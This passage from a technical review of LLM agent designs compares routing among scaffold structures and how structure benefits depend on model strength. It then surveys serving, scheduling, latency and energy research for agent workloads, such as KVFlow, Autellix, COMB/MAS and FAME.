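With 1,000 tokens, the planning call used up the budget before the system could answer. From 1,500 tokens, the planned system led the single-call system by 3 to 5 points. Its prompts first fit the budget at that point, so longer prompts would raise that threshold. At 1,500 tokens, the planned system could write only one candidate and make no repairs, so checking could reject a wrong answer but not replace it. Its lead at that budget therefore probably came from better search queries. At larger budgets, the single-call system could spend its extra tokens only on more evidence. Nolasque and colleagues didn't test a vote over several independent answers, which Huang and colleagues found to be a stronger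 alternative to elaborate structures.

### Choosing a structure for each task

If different tasks suit different structures, a system that always picked the right one would beat any fixed choice. To estimate by how much, Zhou and colleagues counted a task as solved if any structure other than Direct had solved it. This oracle selector reached 74.1% for GPT-5, against 61.8% for ReAct, the best single structure. (These figures weight every task equally, so ReAct's differs from the average in the table.) The paper reports an average gap of 17.1 points over the four models, but the gaps it lists for each model are 12.4, 19.1, 21.6 and 24.1 points, which average 19.3.

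Both figures overstate what a real system could gain. The oracle picks the right answer from five attempts at each task, and the same advantage would improve a single structure run five times, as Bai, Miao and colleagues' plain retries on HotpotQA showed. Zhou and colleagues ran each structure only once per task, so their data can't separate the benefit of using different structures from the benefit of extra attempts. They set the sampling temperature to zero, which reduces variation between runs but, as Bjarnason and colleagues found, doesn't remove it.

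Their practical version of the oracle is a router that uses a simple classifier to predict the best of the six structures from an embedding of the task's text. Each task's training label is the successful structure that used the fewest tokens, which steers the router towards Direct whenever Direct is good enough. They trained one router per model on 70% of the tasks and tested it on the other 229.

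| Method | GPT-5 | Average of four models |
|---|---|---|
| Always Direct | 60.3% | 47.6% |
| Best single structure | 62.4% | 50.3% |
| Router using only simple features, such as length and the benchmark's name | 62.4% | 52.1% |
| Router using the task's text as well | 64.2% | 53.1% |
| Oracle | 72.9% | 68.9% |

With GPT-5, the router solved four more of the 229 tasks than the best single structure. A router that chose mainly by which benchmark a task comes from could get most of the average gain over Direct, so the router seems to learn which kinds of task need tools more than how to tell similar tasks apart. The reduction in token use is more convincing. Routed GPT-5 used about 7,000 tokens per task, half as many as ReAct, because the router sent 66% of tasks to Direct.

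Zhou and colleagues also asked each model to choose its own structure, but they report conflicting results for GPT-5. In the text, GPT-5 scores 67.1% when it chooses for itself, which is described as trailing the learned router, although the router's reported score is 64.2%. If 67.1% is right, GPT-5 chose better than the router. In the detailed results, it scores 60.3%, the same as with Direct, which would mean that choosing didn't help. The paper also reports in one place that GPT-5 chose Direct for 65% of tasks and in another that it chose Direct for all of them. The result is clearer for the weaker models. Qwen3-Max scored 42.4% when choosing for itself, compared with 49.8% with Direct, because it often picked tool-using structures for questions it could answer from memory.

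### Whether stronger models need less structure

Zhou and colleagues conclude that structure mainly compensates for weak models. Their best example is HumanEval, where chain-of-thought raised Qwen3-30B from 18% to 64% and lowered GPT-5 from 85% to 70%. However, answer formats probably distorted the scores on this benchmark. They also report that the gap between Direct and the best structure on MATH500 shrinks from 23 points for Qwen3-30B to zero for GPT-5, but their full results contradict this by showing Direct as the best structure for Qwen3-30B too. Averaged over the ten benchmarks, ReAct beat Direct by 5.0 points for Qwen3-30B, 5.2 for Qwen3-Max and 5.3 for GPT-5, but trailed it by 3.2 for Gemini. On GAIA, the strongest model gained the most.

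In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested the claim on newer models and registered the prediction before collecting data. The experiment compared ReAct with two other structures. One has a planner, an actor and a rater that can send the work back. The other has a planner that writes a plan once and an executor that carries it out with tools. The table covers the 86 medium-difficulty questions, with three attempts each and the models' built-in reasoning modes turned off. It excludes attempts that a software fault ended early.

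| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor | Tokens per attempt, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 476,000; 181,000; 126,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 261,000; 151,000; 85,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 314,000; 314,000; 283,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 718,000; 626,000; 644,000 |
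| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 1,339,000; 601,000; 294,000 |

Opus gained 28 points from the best structure, more than any other model, so Starace rejects the prediction that stronger models are less sensitive to structure. However, ReAct had a web browser while the other structures had a search tool, so part of the gain may come from the tools. The software fault affected only the Claude models, mostly in the two planning structures and probably in longer runs. If the affected attempts count as failures, Opus's gain falls to 14 points.

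The two planning structures had identical tools, but the effect of the rater varied by model. Haiku scored 26 points higher with the rater than without it, while Gemini scored 11 points higher without it. For Sonnet and Opus, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. These results support the idea that weaker models benefit more from an imposed check, at least within this experiment. Planning once and then executing used the fewest tokens for every model except Sonnet.

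In machine learning engineering, strong models seem to do well without an imposed search. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, gave agents 24 hours per competition task to build a prediction model. The largest improvement came from letting the model run commands and edit files itself, instead of having the host run each script it wrote and return any errors. Beyond that, the choice among four search strategies made no significant difference, and adding subagents or parallel agents didn't help. A single long session matched or beat four specialised systems with every frontier model tested. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, one system that imposes a search averaged higher than the single session, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped. These comparisons fixed the time limit but not the number of tokens.

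In software work, the benefit of giving an agent more features depends on the task and the model. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, which has many more features. The extra features helped weaker models most when repairing reported issues, but only the stronger models could make good use of them on open-ended work, such as generating a whole project. Dedicated file tools and subagents designed for the task helped most reliably, while compressing the history could lower scores.

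Stronger models also gained more from some kinds of structure in other experiments. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), a second call to the same model reviews each proposed step before the host runs it. Compared with an automatically improved program, this raised the score by 1 point for GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but lowered it by 12 for Qwen3.6-35B, which replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed and did more harm than good by doing so. A reviewer that is no better than the model it reviews can't be relied on to correct it. This may explain why a stronger model is more useful as the designer of a structure than as its user. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), strong models wrote programs to guide weaker ones, and the best raised a weaker model's score from 0.489 to 0.912. The gains shrank as the guided model got stronger.

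*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) draws a distinction that fits much of this evidence. Parts of a system that make up for a model's weaknesses, such as detailed instructions, tend to become unnecessary as models improve. But the need to manage context or divide up the work doesn't obviously depend on the model's strength, since some tasks will always be too long for one context window.

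The distinction doesn't cover everything, because strong models can still fail to follow a simple procedure they have been given. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to discover. A general agent scored below one designed for these games, even though it had the same information about the rules. The general agent had already been told to reset after losing a game, but moving that decision into ordinary code closed between 34% and 60% of the gap. Instructing the agent to stop and report difficulties, then having the host tell it to continue, also raised its average score by 1.4 to 7.3 points. The improved agents used more tokens, so part of the gain may be due to the extra computation and not to better control.

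## How the structure affects latency, energy and scheduling

Two systems that use the same number of tokens can take very different amounts of time. A serving engine, the software that runs a model on GPUs for many users at once, can better divide limited computing power and memory among requests when it has information about upcoming calls. Agents already generate much of the load on these engines. vLLM (2026), the project behind a widely used open-source engine, cites an OpenAI figure from June 2026 that the coding agent Codex produced 64% of the output tokens that enterprise customers got from Codex and ChatGPT together.

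For each model call, the GPU first processes the whole prompt (prefill), then generates the output one token at a time (decode). Prompt caching saves the results of prefill, known as the KV cache. This cache takes up a lot of GPU memory, so a busy engine regularly has to delete some users' caches to make room for others.

### A path known beforehand

If the path is static, the engine can prepare for calls that haven't arrived yet. The static bridge script always follows a page read with an extraction call that starts with the same instructions. While the page loads, the engine can copy the cache for those instructions into GPU memory. It can also batch the call with those of other users who have reached the same step. It can start independent calls together, so that the run takes only as long as its longest chain of dependent calls, and delete the run's cache after the last extraction.

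*Scepsy* (2026) describes two systems that use a static graph in this way. Parrot batches requests and shares caches according to the graph. Ayo splits prefill so that the GPU can process the known part of a prompt before the rest is ready.

*KVFlow* (Pan, Patel and colleagues, 2025) focuses on which caches to keep. Engines usually delete the least recently used cache. In a cycle of four agents (planner, executor, expresser and reviewer), that rule can delete the expresser's cache just before the expresser runs, because that cache has been idle longest. KVFlow counts the steps until each agent could next run and deletes the caches with the highest counts first. If the expresser needs the results of two executors, which run at steps 1 and 3, its count is max(1, 3) + 1 = 4. If either result is enough, the count is min(1, 3) + 1 = 2. KVFlow also copies the next agent's cache back from main memory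 while the current agent is running. At a branch, it copies the caches of all the agents that might run next, up to a limit.

On a single workflow with long prompts, KVFlow was up to 1.83 times as fast as an engine that also backs up its cache in main memory. With many workflows at once, it was up to 2.19 times as fast. The single-workflow test conditions favoured KVFlow, with ten agents in a fixed sequence, random tokens as prompts and GPUs short of memory.

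### A path that appears during the run

A ReAct loop gives the engine less information for scheduling. After a tool call, another model call with the same history will almost certainly follow, so the cache is worth keeping. But the engine can't predict how long the tool will take, how many model calls remain or whether the next one will be the last.

Some systems make predictions from past runs. *Efficient Serving for Dynamic Agent Workflows with Prediction-based KV-Cache Management* (2026) starts from a graph of the allowed transitions between agents, including retry loops, and forecasts the next agent to choose which caches to delete and which to load early. *SAGA* (2026) scores each cache mainly by predicted reuse, then by how recently the engine used it, then by size. It aims to approximate the best possible rule of deleting whatever the engine will need furthest in the future. *HexAGenT*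 (2026) schedules only the calls that are ready to run, without planning the whole graph.

*Autellix* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) schedules whole agent programs without predicting their paths. It treats a program as a graph of model calls and tool runs that the engine discovers during execution. It addresses the delays of first-come, first-served queues, where a short program can wait behind a long one many times.

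Their scheduler records how much computing time each program has already had. For a program that makes one call at a time, the priority value of a new call is the total running time of the program's earlier calls, and calls with low values run first. A bridge loop whose first three calls took 2, 3 and 4 seconds would submit its fourth with a value of 9, behind any program that had just started. For programs with parallel calls, the value follows the longest chain:

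*p*(*c*) = the maximum of *p*(*k*) + *t*ₖ over the calls *k* that *c* depends on

Here *t*ₖ is the running time of call *k*, and a program's first call has the value 0. In practice the scheduler stores only the longest chain seen so far for each program. It sorts calls into a few priority bands, moves a call down a band when it uses up its time allowance, and moves a call to the top if its program has waited too long relative to the time it has received.

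In Luo and colleagues' worked example, four programs arrive together at an engine that can run two calls at once. Program A has four calls of 4, 3, 1 and 1 steps, B has three of 3, 3 and 4, C has two of 1 and 2, and D has one of 4. First-come, first-served scheduling produces 18 steps of waiting in total. A scheduler that interrupts long calls but ignores which program they belong to also produces 18, because new calls from A and B keep moving ahead in the queue. The program-aware scheduler reduces the total to 12.

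The conference version, *Agentix* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), renames the system and reports 4 to 15 times the throughput of vLLM at the same latency. The fairer comparison is with an engine that has prompt caching and other standard improvements, which gives a gain of 2 to 5 times. Waiting matters most on busy servers, taking up 38.6% of ReAct programs' time in the engine at half load and 87.0% at 90% load.

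The scheduler lowers a program's priority the longer it has run, on the assumption that it will probably keep running. This is sensible when most programs are short and a few are very long, but it gives low priority to a long program that is one call from finishing. In *Presage* (Zhu, Fan and Zhu, 2026), Agentix took nearly twice as long on average to complete a program as an ideal scheduler that was given every program's running time in advance. The paper's own scheduler tries to close this gap by predicting an agent's remaining time from the token counts and durations of its first stages. Compared with first-come, first-served scheduling, it shortened average completion time by 17.7% at one query per second and by 41.8% at four.

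### Model calls, latency and energy in five agent designs

In *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) at KAIST, a Korean university, measured the computing resources that agents use. They compared chain-of-thought prompting, ReAct, Reflexion, LATS and LLMCompiler on HotpotQA, WebShop, HumanEval and the mathematics benchmark MATH, leaving out unsuitable pairs of method and benchmark. The main model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on one GPU, and some tests used the 70-billion version on eight. To compare agents with ordinary chat, they used ShareGPT, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, with one model call per reply.

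The tool-using agents averaged 9.2 times as many model calls as chain-of-thought, and LATS averaged 71.0 calls per request. The 9.2 must exclude LATS or be something other than a mean, since LATS alone would push the mean of the four agents above 17.

Model calls took 69.4% of total time on average and tools 30.2%, but the tool share varied widely by task. A Wikipedia lookup for HotpotQA took 1.2 seconds, while an action in the locally hosted shop took as little as 20 milliseconds. With slow tools, the GPU was idle for up to 54.5% of a run. It can process other users' requests during these gaps. Running many ReAct agents at once on HotpotQA raised throughput from 0.10 to 2.6 queries per second, while average latency on the two tasks tested roughly doubled.

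Adaptive agents also had less predictable latency. When requests ran one at a time, 95% of chat replies finished within 9.7 seconds. For ReAct, 95% of runs finished within 20.7 seconds on HotpotQA and 50.8 seconds on WebShop, although the average WebShop run took only 5.3 seconds. Raising ReAct's step limit eventually stopped improving accuracy, but the slowest runs kept getting slower because a few hard tasks used every step allowed.

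The accuracy gains shrank as agents did more work. When Reflexion was allowed more rounds on HotpotQA, an early 4-point gain took 8.7 extra seconds, while a later gain of the same size took 269.5, 31 times as many. Kim and colleagues tested each setting on only 50 questions, so 4 points is two questions and the exact ratio means little, but the gains shrank for every agent and task. Sampling 16 candidate actions per step instead of one raised LATS's accuracy by 14.4 points. It also cut latency by 196.3 seconds on average, because the calls run in parallel and the search finds an answer sooner, but it needs more GPU memory at once.

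The energy figures are for the most accurate setting of each agent on HotpotQA:

| Model | System | Accuracy | Latency | GPU energy per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat reply (ShareGPT) | – | 4.2 s | 0.32 Wh |
| | Reflexion | 38% | 649 s | 41.53 Wh |
| | LATS | 80% | 381 s | 22.76 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Chat reply (ShareGPT) | – | 6.4 s | 2.55 Wh |
| | Reflexion | 67% | 720 s | 348.41 Wh |
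| | LATS | 82% | 306 s | 158.48 Wh |

The agents used 62 to 137 times as much energy as a chat reply. These figures are for agents run at their highest accuracy, where more computation adds little, and a less intensive setting would use far less energy. The chat replies also answer different and often easier requests, so the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of adaptivity. Kim and colleagues generally used the agents' original code, so the accuracy figures for Reflexion and LATS on HotpotQA probably rely on feedback about whether an answer is correct.

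Kim and colleagues measured energy with one request at a time. Their throughput results suggest that sharing the GPU among many users would cut the energy per query considerably. They estimate that 71.4 million Reflexion queries a day on the 70B model would draw about 1 gigawatt, but this assumes a typical query runs without GPU sharing at the highest-accuracy setting. However, the figures leave out the energy used by the CPU, memory and cooling, which would raise the total.

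### Five workloads on two machines

The CPU matters more for agents whose tools run locally. Raj and colleagues ran their five workloads on two machines, one with a 64-core Intel CPU and an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000 GPU, and the other with a 72-core Nvidia CPU and the faster H200 GPU. Some rows of the table give the share of time spent on a tool, and others give the share spent on the model.

| Workload | Activity measured | First machine | Second machine |
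|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval pipeline (Haystack) | Searching documents | 81–83% | Up to 89% |
| Web-search pipeline (LangChain) | Summarising pages | 48–55% | 40–45% |
| Toolformer | Running the model | 88% | 77% |
| SWE-agent | Executing code | 25–38% | Up to 65% |
| ChemCrow, large molecules | Computing 3D shapes | 85% | 88% |
| ChemCrow, medium molecules | Running the model | 58% | 53% |

A faster GPU speeds up only the model's part of a run. In the Haystack pipeline, retrieval took about 82% of the time on the first machine, so a faster GPU could shorten a run by at most about 18%. For SWE-agent, suppose a run on the first machine takes 100 seconds, 38 of them executing code. If code execution takes just as long on the second machine but makes up 65% of the run, the whole run takes about 58 seconds. The model's part is then about three times as fast, but the whole run is only about 1.7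 times as fast.

These shares depend on the setup. The Haystack pipeline compares each question with every passage in a 115 GB collection, which is more accurate than an approximate search but much slower. The models have at most 32 billion parameters, and a larger model would account for a larger share. In the web-search pipeline, the time to fetch pages varied with the network.

CPU energy follows a similar pattern. On the second machine, the CPU used 61% of the Haystack pipeline's dynamic energy (the energy above what the machine draws when idle) but only 11–18% of Toolformer's. For SWE-agent, the CPU's share rose from 10–16% in small batches to 33% with 128 requests at once. A GPU-only measurement like Kim and colleagues' would miss more than half of the dynamic energy of a retrieval pipeline like Haystack's.

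### Scheduling for the CPU and the GPU

GPUs handle large batches well, but CPUs slow down once there are more jobs than cores. For the web-search pipeline, doubling the batch from 64 to 128 requests barely increased throughput on either machine. Raj and colleagues designed two schedulers around this limit.

The first, COMB, splits a large batch into smaller ones sized to suit the CPU, and starts the next small batch's tools while the GPU works on the previous one. If 128 requests run no more efficiently than 64, two batches of 64 let the first half finish in about half the time, while the second half finishes when it would have anyway. In such a test, median latency improved by up to 1.7 times. SWE-agent's throughput still rose by 15–18% when the batch size grew from 64 to 128, so splitting its batches without overlap made the slowest requests take longer.

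When requests arrive continuously, COMB limits how many run at once. For the web-search pipeline at 13 requests a second, a limit of 64 instead of 256 made the time from starting a request to finishing it 2.9 times shorter at the median and 3.9 times shorter at the 90th percentile. With time spent in the queue included, it was 1.6 and 1.8 times shorter.

The second scheduler, MAS, is for a mix of CPU-heavy requests, which use tools heavily, and GPU-heavy requests, which only need the model. With a single queue, the more common type takes most of the places. MAS gives CPU-heavy requests a quota of 64 places and GPU-heavy requests a quota of 128, with 32 more that either can use. When a quarter of requests were GPU-heavy, their latency on the first machine improved by up to 2.37 times at the median and 2.49 times at the 90th percentile, while CPU-heavy requests were hardly affected. On a machine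 with only 16 CPU cores, the median latency of GPU-heavy requests improved by up to 10.1 times.

### Whether the category predicts the bottleneck

Neither scheduler uses the path, the flow or the orchestrator. MAS sorts requests by the processor they load most, and the profiling supports that choice. ChemCrow is model-orchestrated, dynamic and multi-step for every molecule, but its workload is mostly computing shapes for large molecules and mostly running the model for medium ones. SWE-agent's category is also the same on both machines, but the larger share of its workload shifts from the model to the code it runs.

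The two static, single-step pipelines both spend a large share of their time on CPU tools, but this similarity could easily come from the tools Raj and colleagues chose. Kim and colleagues found that ReAct's tool time was substantial with Wikipedia and negligible in the simulated shop, even though the agent design was the same. A retrieval pipeline that called a fast remote search service would probably spend most of its time on the model.

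Server load also changes which structure is faster. Zhu and colleagues compared ReAct with a system that has a more predictable path, which samples several answers in parallel and merges them. Both used the same model and the same mathematics problems, and their accuracy was almost equal, at 62.1% and 61.2%. On a lightly loaded server, parallel sampling took 20.3 seconds on average and ReAct took 26.9. With three times as many requests, parallel sampling took 82.5 seconds and ReAct took 29.5, because the extra branches competed for the same GPUs.

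The *agentic serving* guide from llm-d, an open-source serving project, also groups agents by the demands they make. It separates parallel fan-out, which depends on cache sharing and on the slowest branch, from long reasoning, which shifts work to the decode phase. A tree search and a simple vote over 20 samples are both parallel fan-out, although their execution paths are quite different.

The execution path can still affect whether a scheduler can classify a request in time. MAS has to label each request as CPU-heavy or GPU-heavy when it arrives. This was easy in the tests because the GPU-heavy requests used no tools, and it is also easy for a fixed pipeline with a known tool. For ChemCrow, the label depends on the molecule, and for a coding agent, it depends on which programs the model later runs.

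A scheduler can respond to what an agent is doing at the moment. *Astraea* (2025) schedules agents according to whether they are computing or waiting for a tool. *FAME* (Kollorath, Jha and colleagues, 2026) shuts an agent down during long tool calls to avoid paying for its cloud function while it waits. It saves the agent's state and restarts the agent when the tool finishes. On a machine-learning task whose tools run for minutes to hours, keeping the agent running throughout cost 35 to 81 times as much in infrastructure as FAME did. A cheaper service that waited for each tool inside a cloud function hit the function's 15-minute limit on three of ten rounds. FAME also runs ReAct, Reflexion and LLMCompiler, and for all of them it chooses between waiting and suspending by how long the tool takes.
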